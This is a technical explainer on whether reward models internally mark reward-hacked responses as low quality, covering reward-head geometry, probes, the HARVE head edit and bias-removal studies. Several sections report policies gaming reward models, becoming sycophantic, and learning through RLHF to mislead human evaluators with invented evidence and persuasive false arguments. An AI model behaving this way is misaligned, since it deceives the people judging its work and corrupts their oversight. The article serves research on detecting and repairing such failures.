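# Whether a reward model internally registers a hacked output as low quality

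## How a reward model produces a score, and what it could mean to register a hack

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers build it to train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score high. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, developers have largely replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer. No program can check a short story or a counselling session, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models are still useful for such work.

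The score is only an estimate, though, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds bad responses that score high. The obvious explanation is that the reward model has no information that distinguishes them from good ones. Alternatively, an earlier stage of the model's computation may have separated them from good responses before the final step discarded the difference. Testing this requires some knowledge of how the model computes the score, and some care with the word "registers", which can cover claims of very different strength.

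### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. This vector is the hidden state. Every layer of the network computes something and adds the result to the hidden state: an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms what is there. In an ordinary language model the last hidden state goes into a large matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a value, and the next word comes from those values. To make a reward model, developers take that matrix out and put a reward head in its place, usually a single weight vector w and a constant b:

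r = w·h + b

Here h is the final hidden state of the last token and r is the score. The model computes the score from the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no other position can draw on the complete response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all other positions, both in training and in use.

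*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, uses the fact that each block only adds to the hidden state. Once the final normalisation is folded into w, the score is an exact sum of one term for the input embedding and one for each attention and feed-forward block. Terms can be positive or negative, so a high score may include a negative term that was too small to offset large positive ones.

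Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Nadaf's experiments, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which the reward head turns into a single score. If two final hidden states differ only in a direction at right angles to w, the two responses get the same score, however large the difference is. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state had just two coordinates, the first tracking how polished a response looks and the second whether it is correct, and that training had produced w = (1, 0) and b = 0. A good answer at (2, 2) and a polished wrong answer at (2, −2) would both score 2. Real hidden states don't come with labelled coordinates, but the geometry is the same, so it is sensible to look for a signal in the hidden state that is lost in the score.

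### What training asks of the score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described a method for training reward models that later work has mostly kept. They took a model they had already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, added a randomly initialised reward head, and trained the result on human comparisons, in which a labeller picks the better of two summaries of the same post. They released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

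The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a preferred response with score r⁺ and a rejected one with score r⁻, the loss is

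loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score has no meaning by itself. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0. The loss is computed only on pairs in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the scores of responses unlike those. It also does not push the network to erase information that the head ignores. A reward model starts out as a language model whose hidden states already contain a great deal of information about text, and much of that information may survive the conversion.

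The policy is then trained in a loop in which it writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy gave a response a much higher probability than the SFT model did. The SFT model is the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model had seen.

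### Hacked outputs, found and made

A hacked output is a response that scores high but is poor by the standard the score was meant to track. Stiennon and colleagues produced examples by optimising a summarisation policy too hard against one of their smaller reward models. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The researchers printed eight of these summaries, and all eight contain the triple question mark and a "pls". In a related experiment with an earlier reward model, they varied the strength of optimisation and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually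 became anti-correlated with them.

Reward hacking still occurs with newer models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy against one reward model for fiction and another for counselling. The reward model scores kept climbing, while an outside benchmark for each task rose and then fell (from 58.9 to 54.8 for fiction, and from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling). By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay". The researchers then retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which replies with these habits lost to better ones. A new policy trained against this reward model hacked it too, mostly in different ways.

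Starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when it happens too often, and a reward model can't detect the frequency because it scores one reply at a time. Searching its hidden states therefore couldn't reveal a sign that the model registers this overuse as low quality, since the overuse is visible only across thousands of outputs. The gymnastics summary is a cleaner test because all the evidence against it is in the text being scored.

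Optimisation can happen without training. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed model writes N responses to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is selected. When N is large, this method also finds responses that score well for bad reasons, and some of the clearest evidence comes from it.

Other evidence comes from bad responses that researchers wrote or assembled themselves. The benchmark LLMBar, for instance, has an adversarial part made of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. Researchers know in advance which response in such a pair is bad and why, but these responses differ from hacked outputs. A person writing a misleading answer has to guess what will mislead, whereas optimisation selects whatever the reward model overrates. Results from Stiennon and colleagues show how large the difference can be. When they swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries,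 their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Yet optimising against a smaller reward model in the same project produced summaries containing non-words such as "postponees".

One detection method has already failed because of this gap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. The probe detected deliberately planted flaws in a policy's code almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on misleading outputs that had arisen from ordinary RLHF. It used the policy's activations rather than a reward model's, so the failure does not carry over directly. It is still a good reason to check what kind of bad response researchers used to test an internal signal.

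### Would the raters have approved?

Wen and colleagues distinguish the true quality of an output, the rating that people give it, and the learned reward that stands in for the ratings. A hack can exploit the gap between quality and ratings, or the gap between ratings and the learned reward.

Their own experiments concern the gap between quality and ratings. They trained a policy to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of the reward models they used was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policy had learned to cherry-pick evidence, invent it, and build consistent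 arguments for false conclusions. An output like this can be called a rater-approved hack. The reward model was trained to predict human approval, and people do approve of the output, so the high score is a correct prediction.

The gymnastics summary is a rater-rejected hack. No labeller would have picked it over a normal summary, so the score is wrong by the reward model's own training target.

An internal sign that an output is bad would mean different things in the two cases. If the hidden states separate a persuasive false answer from a true one, that need not conflict with the high score, because a reward model could represent both truth and approval but output only approval, as its training requires. If the hidden states mark the gymnastics summary as bad, they conflict with the score on approval itself, which the model was trained to predict. Only this second finding points to a fault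 somewhere between the representation and the score.

This distinction can be hard to make in practice. The evaluators in Wen's study were under time pressure, and they were not the raters whose votes had trained the reward model. With an hour per question, they might have rejected many of the answers they accepted. The classification depends on whether the raters who supplied the training comparisons would have approved the output under the conditions in which they worked, and few experiments check this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label responses as hacked according to a list of common patterns. This is a reasonable way to get labels at scale, but it does not show whether human raters would have been fooled by the responses.

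### Three claims about what a model registers

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of 64 models that evaluate text, distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse when they talk about what a model "knows".

In the weakest sense, a reward model registers a hack if its hidden states contain decodable information about whether a response is hacked. To test this, researchers freeze the model, collect its hidden states for many labeled responses, and train a probe to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on responses it has not seen, the hidden states carry that information, or something correlated with it in that dataset, such as length. This does not show that any later part of the model uses the information.

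To test what causally influences the score, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the score moves. They can add a vector, remove a direction, or copy in activations from another response. At the final hidden state h of a reward model, no experiment is needed, because adding a vector v changes the score by exactly w·v, which is zero for any direction perpendicular to w. Changes at earlier layers do have to be tested, because everything downstream can be affected by them. Nadaf did this in two reward models. The blocks' contributions add up exactly to the score, but a block's contribution did not predict how much the score moved when Nadaf swapped that block's activations between a good and a bad response (the average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03).

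Causal use is the strongest claim, meaning that the model relied on the information when it produced this score. Causal influence does not establish causal use, because an intervention can put the hidden state into a configuration that never occurs in normal operation. A direction that changes the score when a researcher intervenes on it may therefore play no role when the model runs normally. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue for decodability and causal influence in their judges, and state that they have not shown causal use.

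A hacked output could also score high even if the reward model causally uses its representation of the fault. The model might lower the score for the fault but raise it more for confident tone or tidy layout. This failure needs a different repair from one where the fault is decodable but w gives it no weight, or one where the fault never appears in the hidden states.

### Bad and unusual

Even an experiment that accounts for the other three distinctions can fail to separate a hidden state that marks a response as bad from one that is merely unlike the hidden states of ordinary responses.

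In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give an example of a reward model scoring a response highly even though its hidden states for that response were atypical. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical responses, and used its prediction error to measure how atypical a new response was. One test question asked for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do. Out of 1,000 responses, the reward model ranked first one that halved the wrong person's total and answered 50 pounds instead of 100. With a penalty for atypicality, the same response dropped to 996th place.

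The researchers, who trained their detector without any labels for right and wrong, think it probably reacted to the response's format rather than its mistake. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked line, and the response had none. If they are right, the detector might also flag a correct solution without the marked line, and a wrong one that followed the format could pass. Even so, unusual answers are wrong often enough that penalizing them is useful. On that set of grade-school problems, with 512 candidates per question, the penalty raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. But an answer is unusual only relative to some reference set, here the same language model's answers to training questions, so an unusually good answer also counts as unusual.

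To test whether a reward model registers hacks, researchers can compare poor responses that optimisation produced and that scored high with good responses that scored about the same. The scores must match because the score is a function of the final hidden state, so a probe that recovered only the score would still separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. The first question is whether the hidden states distinguish the two groups and, if so, whether the difference reflects quality or only familiarity. The next questions are whether editing that difference changes the score, and whether the model relied on it to reach the original score. The last is whether the original raters would have approved of the hacked response. That answer determines whether there was an error for the hidden states to contradict. It also bears on how closely the case resembles the problem of eliciting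 latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it has represented.

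## How the last layer can separate good from hacked responses while the score does not

The last step of a reward model's computation is simple enough to study with pen and paper. Suppose that a good response and a hacked response to the same prompt have final hidden states h_good and h_hacked, and call the difference between them the shift, s = h_hacked − h_good. When the reward head turns both hidden states into scores, the constant b cancels, and the gap between the scores is

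r_hacked − r_good = w·s = |w| |s| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weight vector w. The gap vanishes at 90 degrees, as in the earlier example of the polished wrong answer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to w. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a randomly drawn direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The hidden states of a trained model are far from random, but this is a useful yardstick for the cosines that researchers report. A signal of ordinary size will barely move the score unless training has lined it up with w. (Methods that look for latent outliers escape this restriction, since they measure distance in many directions at once.)

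### A worked example

A signal can also lose without being perpendicular to w. Take a hidden state with two coordinates, correctness and polish, and a reward head w = (0.2, 1.0) with b = 0. The good response is correct and a little rough, at (1.0, 0.4). The hacked response is wrong and very polished, at (−1.0, 1.2). Their scores are

good: 0.2 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.6

hacked: 0.2 × (−1.0) + 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.0

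The first coordinate separates the two responses completely. The head gives it some weight, so being wrong lowers the hacked response's score by 0.4 points relative to the good one. But the hacked response's extra polish adds 0.8 points, so it still scores 0.4 higher. If the two weights were swapped, the good response would score 1.08 and the hacked one −0.76, with the same hidden states.

### Do real models underweight useful features?

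The idea that a network can learn the right features but weight them badly comes from work on image classifiers. These often rely on a spurious feature, such as the background behind an animal, that correlates with the label in the training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reported that such classifiers also learn the relevant features, but that the last layer can give the spurious ones a high weight. Retraining only that layer fixed much of the problem. *Freeze then Train* (2022), however, reported that ordinary training learns the relevant features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Retraining the last layer cannot recover features that the earlier layers failed to learn.

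Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models more directly in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They took a frozen reward model and 550,000 preference pairs, and computed the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences varied most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the differences varied most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward head. They compared the first 100 with a single head they had trained in the usual way on the same hidden states.

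The most relevant comparison is on Chat Hard, a benchmark category that includes the adversarial LLMBar pairs. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the trained head picked the better response only 46.7% of the time, while the fourth direction from the analysis picked it 66.0% of the time. Luo and colleagues chose this direction as the best of 100 on the test itself, which inflates the result. But on roughly 400 pairs, the best of 100 useless directions would reach only about 56% by luck. So the small model's last layer held information about these pairs that its trained head did not use. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.4% and 69.5%, and a gain that small could easily be luck.

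### How HARVE edits the head

In *HARVE* (June 2026), Liu, Bo and colleagues tried to repair the weights directly, changing only w and doing no training. Their method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one good and one with a deliberate fault. The researchers sort the pairs by the pattern of the fault.

1. For a given reward model, choose the three or four patterns on which it does worst. These are the target patterns.
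2. Within each target pattern, keep only the fooled pairs, meaning those in which the faulty response gets the higher score.
3. Subtract the good response's final hidden state from the faulty one's, average this shift over the fooled pairs, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one "hacking direction" v per pattern.
4. Find the subspace that contains all these directions and build the matrix P that projects any vector onto it. The directions can overlap, so the researchers use a singular value decomposition to get perpendicular axes for the subspace.
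5. Replace the reward head with w_new = w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

The edit leaves the transformer unchanged, so every response keeps the same hidden state. At α = 1, the edit removes the part of w that lies in the subspace. Projecting the subspace out of the final hidden states would give the same scores, and other researchers remove bias directions this way.

The effect of the edit on a hacking direction follows from the algebra. Since v already lies in the subspace, Pv = v, and so

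w_new·v = w·v − α w·Pv = (1 − α) w·v

The edit multiplies the score effect of the estimated shift by (1 − α). In the worked example, the shift from the good to the hacked response is (−2.0, 0.8), which raises the score by 0.4. If this is the only fooled pair, Pw is about (−0.17, 0.07), and the edited heads are as follows.

| Reward head | Weight on correctness | Weight on polish | Good response | Hacked response |
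|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Edited, α = 1 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edited, α = 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Removing the component entirely (α = 1) only produces a tie. For the good response to win, α has to be greater than 1, so that the shift lowers the score instead of raising it. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight models. At 2.50, a shift that used to add one point subtracts 1.5.

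After the edit, the model will therefore always rank the average fooled pair used to estimate a direction correctly, whatever the direction represents. If the labels had been swapped so that the good responses were called hacked, the same algebra would have reversed the model's preference just as reliably. Only pairs not used to estimate the directions can provide evidence that the method has found anything useful.

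### The benchmark

To get such pairs, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns. Eight patterns come from law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers with the help of language models and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. In one pattern, the faulty answer cites made-up sources. In others, it leaves out an element of a legal test, reverses the burden of proof, or removes hedges such as "generally" and "in most cases". The 419 pairs for the other five patterns come from LLMBar.

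One pair concerns a tenant who withheld rent over mould and unreliable heating. The good answer sets out the available defences without citing any cases. The faulty one covers much the same ground but adds fabricated or unsupported authority, including a case called *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*

No policy produced these faults by optimising against a reward model. A faulty response that scores below its partner isn't a hacked output in the sense used here, so the data are relevant only because the second step selects fooled pairs. This selection leaves very little data. The training split has 18 to 20 pairs per target pattern, and the models got about nine of them wrong on average. In several cases the researchers estimated a direction in a space of 3,072 to 6,144 dimensions from only three fooled pairs.

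Before any editing, eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, where chance is 50%. Some results on particular patterns were very poor. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, preferred the properly hedged legal answer only 21.4% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

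### What the edit improved

On unseen pairs from the target patterns, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points, but their figures for the individual models average 24.0. The gain is large either way, and every model improved by at least 15 points.

They compared the edit with fine-tuning on the same fault pairs mixed with general preference data, and report that the edit beat the better fine-tuned version by 13.7 points. The comparison is weaker than that margin suggests, because the fine-tuning kept the reward head frozen and adjusted the layers before it for fewer than 200 steps. If the problem lies in the head's weights, a better comparison would be with a head retrained on the same pairs, which the researchers did not include.

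The researchers write that the edit improved accuracy on patterns outside the target set for all eight models, but their results table shows small falls for three: 0.4 points for GRM-Llama-3.2, 1.6 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 and 1.9 for the largest InternLM2 model. Across all eight, accuracy on these patterns rose by an average of about 1 point.

The LLMBar pairs are a harder test because they come from a different source and were not used to estimate the directions. Accuracy on LLMBar responses that answer the wrong question rose by 5.7 points on average, with six of the eight models improving. Accuracy on responses whose polish hides an error fell by about 1 point. Directions estimated from legal answers therefore helped with some unrelated faults, but not with polished errors, the group that most resembles the usual description of reward hacking.

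Another test used the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Seven of the eight models improved, and RM-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained 20.7 points. But the preferred response in these hard pairs is always the more plainly styled one, so a head that simply penalized polished style would improve too. GRM-Llama-3.2 partly fits this explanation, since its accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics. The researchers also considered RM-Bench accuracy when choosing α, so the test is not fully independent.

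### Is the direction a sign that the response is bad?

An edited head is still a single weight vector applied to the same final hidden state, so if it ranks unseen pairs better, that state already contained the information it needed and the original head used it poorly. The held-out gains therefore show that the last layer registers many of these faulty responses in the weakest of the three senses, which is that it carries decodable information separating them from good ones.

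HARVE cannot show that the model represented the responses as bad without this affecting the score, because of how it chooses its pairs. In every fooled pair the shift raises the score, so the average shift must raise it as well, and the resulting direction is one that raises the original head's score. A pure "this is bad" signal with no effect on the score would be at right angles to w. Its projection Pw would be zero, and the edit would leave the head unchanged.

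Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between w and the average shift. It was −0.05 on average over all training pairs and +0.24 over fooled pairs alone. They take the increase as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards. But selecting fooled pairs guarantees a positive cosine, so only its size is informative. A cosine of 0.24 is far above the yardstick of 0.016, yet only about 6% of the shift's squared length lies along w. The remaining 94% has no effect on the score. It could contain a sign of badness, along with every other difference between the two texts and substantial noise from averaging so few pairs.

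The edit can draw on that unused part. In the table above, it more than doubled the weight on correctness and barely reduced the weight on polish, because the shift contained both a loss of correctness and a gain in polish. The edit would have made the weight on correctness positive even if it had started at zero. HARVE could therefore be recovering a neglected quality signal in the real models.

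The gains could also occur if the hidden states held no information about correctness. Suppose the good response sat at (0, 0.4) and the hacked one at (0, 1.2). The same edit at α = 1.25 would produce the head (0.2, −0.25), which would score the good response −0.1 and the hacked one −0.3. The ranking would be right, but only because the head now penalises polish, and it would also lower the score of a polished answer that was correct.

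Many of the patterns have a surface marker that, like polish, a head could use to separate the responses without detecting the fault. Where the fault is a made-up source, a head that penalised all case citations would do well. Where the fault is missing hedges, favouring hedged answers would be enough. Matching the responses by length doesn't remove these markers, and the match is imperfect. The faulty answers average 1.01 times as many words as the good ones, but for the two citation patterns the target pairs differ by 28 to 44 tokens on average. A decisive test would use pairs in which the marker doesn't accompany the fault, such as good answers with genuine citations paired with bad answers that have none.

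Liu and colleagues checked for one broad kind of marker, style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the hidden states of the longest and shortest good responses, which they take to capture elaboration, vocabulary and confidence as well as length. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with it. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part at right angles to it, and removed each from the head separately. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the target patterns by 0.81 points on average, with changes ranging from −15.4 to +8.6 across models. Removing only the remainder raised accuracy by 5.32 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.67.

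These results count against the idea that the edit only removes a preference for long, elaborate answers. The researchers also conclude that hacking comes from directions that interact, because removing the whole direction had a larger effect than the effects of removing each part combined. This can happen without any interaction, because a linear head adds up its inputs and accuracy changes only when the gap between two scores crosses zero. Suppose style adds 0.2 to a hacked response's lead, the remainder adds another 0.2, and other differences subtract 0.1, leaving a lead of 0.3. Removing either part cuts the lead to 0.1, so the hacked response still scores higher. Removing both changes it to −0.1, so the good response scores higher.

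Nadaf's measurements give another reason to be cautious about interpreting a direction by its name. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, one of the eight models that HARVE edits, he estimated directions for six traits by contrasting examples. All six had cosines with w between 0.25 and 0.34, while the hacking directions in the same model have cosines between 0.20 and 0.38. The direction for helpfulness, a trait people want, has a cosine of 0.29, so it is about as closely aligned with the head as the hacking directions are. Confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) also both have positive cosines, although they should be opposites. Their directions probably share some other property of the example texts that the head rewards, so each label describes only part of its direction.

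Some of the fooled pairs may also contain hacks that the raters would have approved. The good answers in RewardHackBench are good by lawyers' standards, but the raters who compared answers to train a reward model may have had no legal training and might have preferred an answer that cited *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.* In such cases the edit replaced the raters' standard with a stricter one. Liu and colleagues did not collect ratings from ordinary labellers, so their data can't show which fooled pairs were errors relative to the model's own training target.

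### Training a policy on an edited head

HARVE's tests all use fixed responses. No policy was trained against the edited models, so the tests did not search for new responses that those models might overrate. Nadaf had already called it an open question whether an edit to the head would carry over to reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues say they did not study it.

Three of the researchers took a first step with a related method, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026). It edits the head along directions for seven attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user for the sake of it). For each attribute, it finds the direction C along which hidden states vary with that attribute, and subtracts a multiple of w's component along C from w. It uses the largest change that lowers accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most 2 points. For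 each new set of responses, it then selects up to four edits without knowing which responses people preferred.

One test uses 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models agreed with the human choice 32.8% of the time before the edit and 50.8% after it, which is a big improvement but only about chance. The edited heads had largely stopped scoring by style, but on average their scores did not predict which response people preferred.

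The researchers also trained two small policies against RM-Mistral, which HARVE also edits. Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original head, and 285 after training with the edited head. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 with the original head, and 4.53 with the edited head. For the other policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edited head reduced verbosity and sycophancy, but quality was nearly the same with either head (4.01 and 4.02).

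So an edit to the head can change what a policy learns, at least for attributes that researchers have named in advance. The runs are weaker evidence about hacking, because the original head had not lowered quality and the edit therefore had no decline to prevent. Liu and colleagues also did not keep optimising until the policies found something else to exploit. Each edit changes the head's weights in at most a few directions and leaves them unchanged in thousands of others. When Baldo and colleagues corrected their counselling reward model for known habits, the next policy found mostly different habits.

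## What probes and sparse features find inside reward models

A reward model starts out as a language model, which has to represent something about the quality of a text to predict how it continues. In 2025 work, for example, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated correct from incorrect solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, with about 80% accuracy. Several open reward models are built on Llama models of this size and may inherit this information.

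HARVE was poorly suited to finding an internal sign that a hacked output is low quality, because it estimated its directions only from pairs that the reward model had already scored wrongly. Researchers can instead train a probe on labels that don't depend on the score, such as whether an answer is correct or contains a hedge. They can then test whether the probe predicts those labels from the hidden states, and what happens to the score when they remove that information.

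### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest kind of probe uses a difference of means. Researchers collect the hidden states of two groups of responses that differ in one property, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p, and the product p·h measures how strongly a new response shows the property. Null-space projection then removes that component from the hidden state:

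h_null = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. This has the same effect on the scores as HARVE's single-direction edit of the reward head.

Part of the result again follows from the algebra, because at α = 1 the two groups used to build the probe must get the same average score, whatever p represents. The informative questions are whether the bias also vanishes on new responses and what the scores still distinguish once the averages match.

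### Hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied this method to five reward models: four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. For one probe, on hedging, they wrote answers to arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning questions in two forms, one that simply states the answer and one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

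Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The penalty ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest of the recent ones. After the projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Across all models and question sets, hedged correct answers beat plainly stated wrong ones in an average of 44% of comparisons before the projection and 66% after it.

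The researchers then divided the questions by whether the unedited model had ranked the correct answer first when no answer was hedged. The edited models scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 65% of the time on average when it had, and 40% of the time when it hadn't. Fein and colleagues conclude that the strength of the preference for hedging depends on the model's true uncertainty. A stronger interpretation, which goes beyond their conclusion, is that the unedited model already represented when it was likely to be wrong, and that a bias against hedging masked this.

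The data support only the narrower claim that the edited models followed their own original ranking, including its mistakes. Both versions in this comparison give the correct answer, so there would be no reason for a model that tracked the truth to favour the hedged one on the questions it got wrong. The scores of the unhedged answers already showed the original ranking.

The same pattern would appear if a hedge, once the average penalty is removed, simply weakened the effect of the answer that follows it. An answer that scores 4 when stated directly might score 2 with a hedge, and one that scores −4 might score −2. The direct version would then win when the model rates the answer highly, and the hedged version would win when it rates the answer poorly, even if the model had no information beyond what its score already reflects.

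In one sense, the bias still masked the model's information about correctness. When a hedged correct answer lost to a direct wrong one, that information contributed to the score, but the penalty for the hedge outweighed it, as the bonus for polish did in the earlier worked example.

### What is left when a bias is removed

Length gives a cleaner test because it separates models whose bias masked information about correctness from one that had almost no such information. For each of a set of grade-school math problems, Fein and colleagues took a wrong solution, a correct solution of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct solution nearly three times as long. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after removing a length direction.

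| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Padded correct, before | Padded correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The four recent models penalised length, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers. Removing the length direction restored much of the lost accuracy in three of them, so those models already contained a usable signal of correctness. The DeBERTa model's 83.7% had come from favouring long answers, and it did no better than chance once that bias was removed. Finding and removing a bias therefore doesn't imply that the model also encoded which answer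 was correct.

A direction can also carry useful information along with the bias. In another experiment, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. They then correlated that choice with whether the model had originally picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the preference for a confident label had evidently carried information about whether the model had picked correctly.

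None of the answers in these experiments came from optimising against a reward model. The closest test Fein and colleagues ran was best-of-N, in which each reward model chose among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, with and without the length direction. Removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. The four recent models chose a wrong solution for roughly 28% to 34% of the problems either way. Some of those problems may have had no correct candidate, but on the others selection exploited a flaw other than length.

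On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, mean accuracy was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. The researchers offer this as evidence that the edits do no harm. It also means the removed biases hadn't been hiding a more accurate judgement on ordinary comparisons.

### Biases that resisted removal

Sycophancy is a more worrying bias because a policy that agrees with a user's false belief may well please the user as well as the reward model. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and looked only at questions the reward model had answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored it above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time.

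Removing a direction for agreement made Skywork-Qwen-8B less responsive to users in general, reducing both harmful and helpful agreement. On one question set, the model followed wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after it. On questions it had originally got wrong, the share it corrected after a correct suggestion fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

To find out why, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for a classifier for hedging. If the last layer barely distinguishes endorsing a falsehood from endorsing a truth, it contains little unused signal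 that a better reward head could pick up.

That reading may be too strong, because the classifier has to use a single boundary for all questions, and hidden states differ between questions for many reasons besides correctness. A reward model is normally used to compare responses to the same prompt, where such differences cancel. Skywork-Qwen-8B still ranked the correct answer above the user's wrong one about three times in four, so its final hidden states must separate the two within most questions. A classifier trained on the difference between paired responses would be a better test.

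Fein and colleagues also put model style in the resistant group. They found that scores correlate weakly with how much a response resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that this bias is resistant is weak, because they report no scores after removing a style direction. In four of the five models, removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to about 0.54, about the same as for hedging, which they class as easy to remove.

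### Reading the score at every layer

All these probes use the last layer. If a reward model first marks a hacked output as bad and a later block then overrides the mark, the evidence would lie further back. The Reward Lens, part of the software library by Nadaf, is a way to look for it. It applies the reward head to the hidden state after each layer ℓ, as if the computation had stopped there:

r^(ℓ) = w·h^(ℓ) + b

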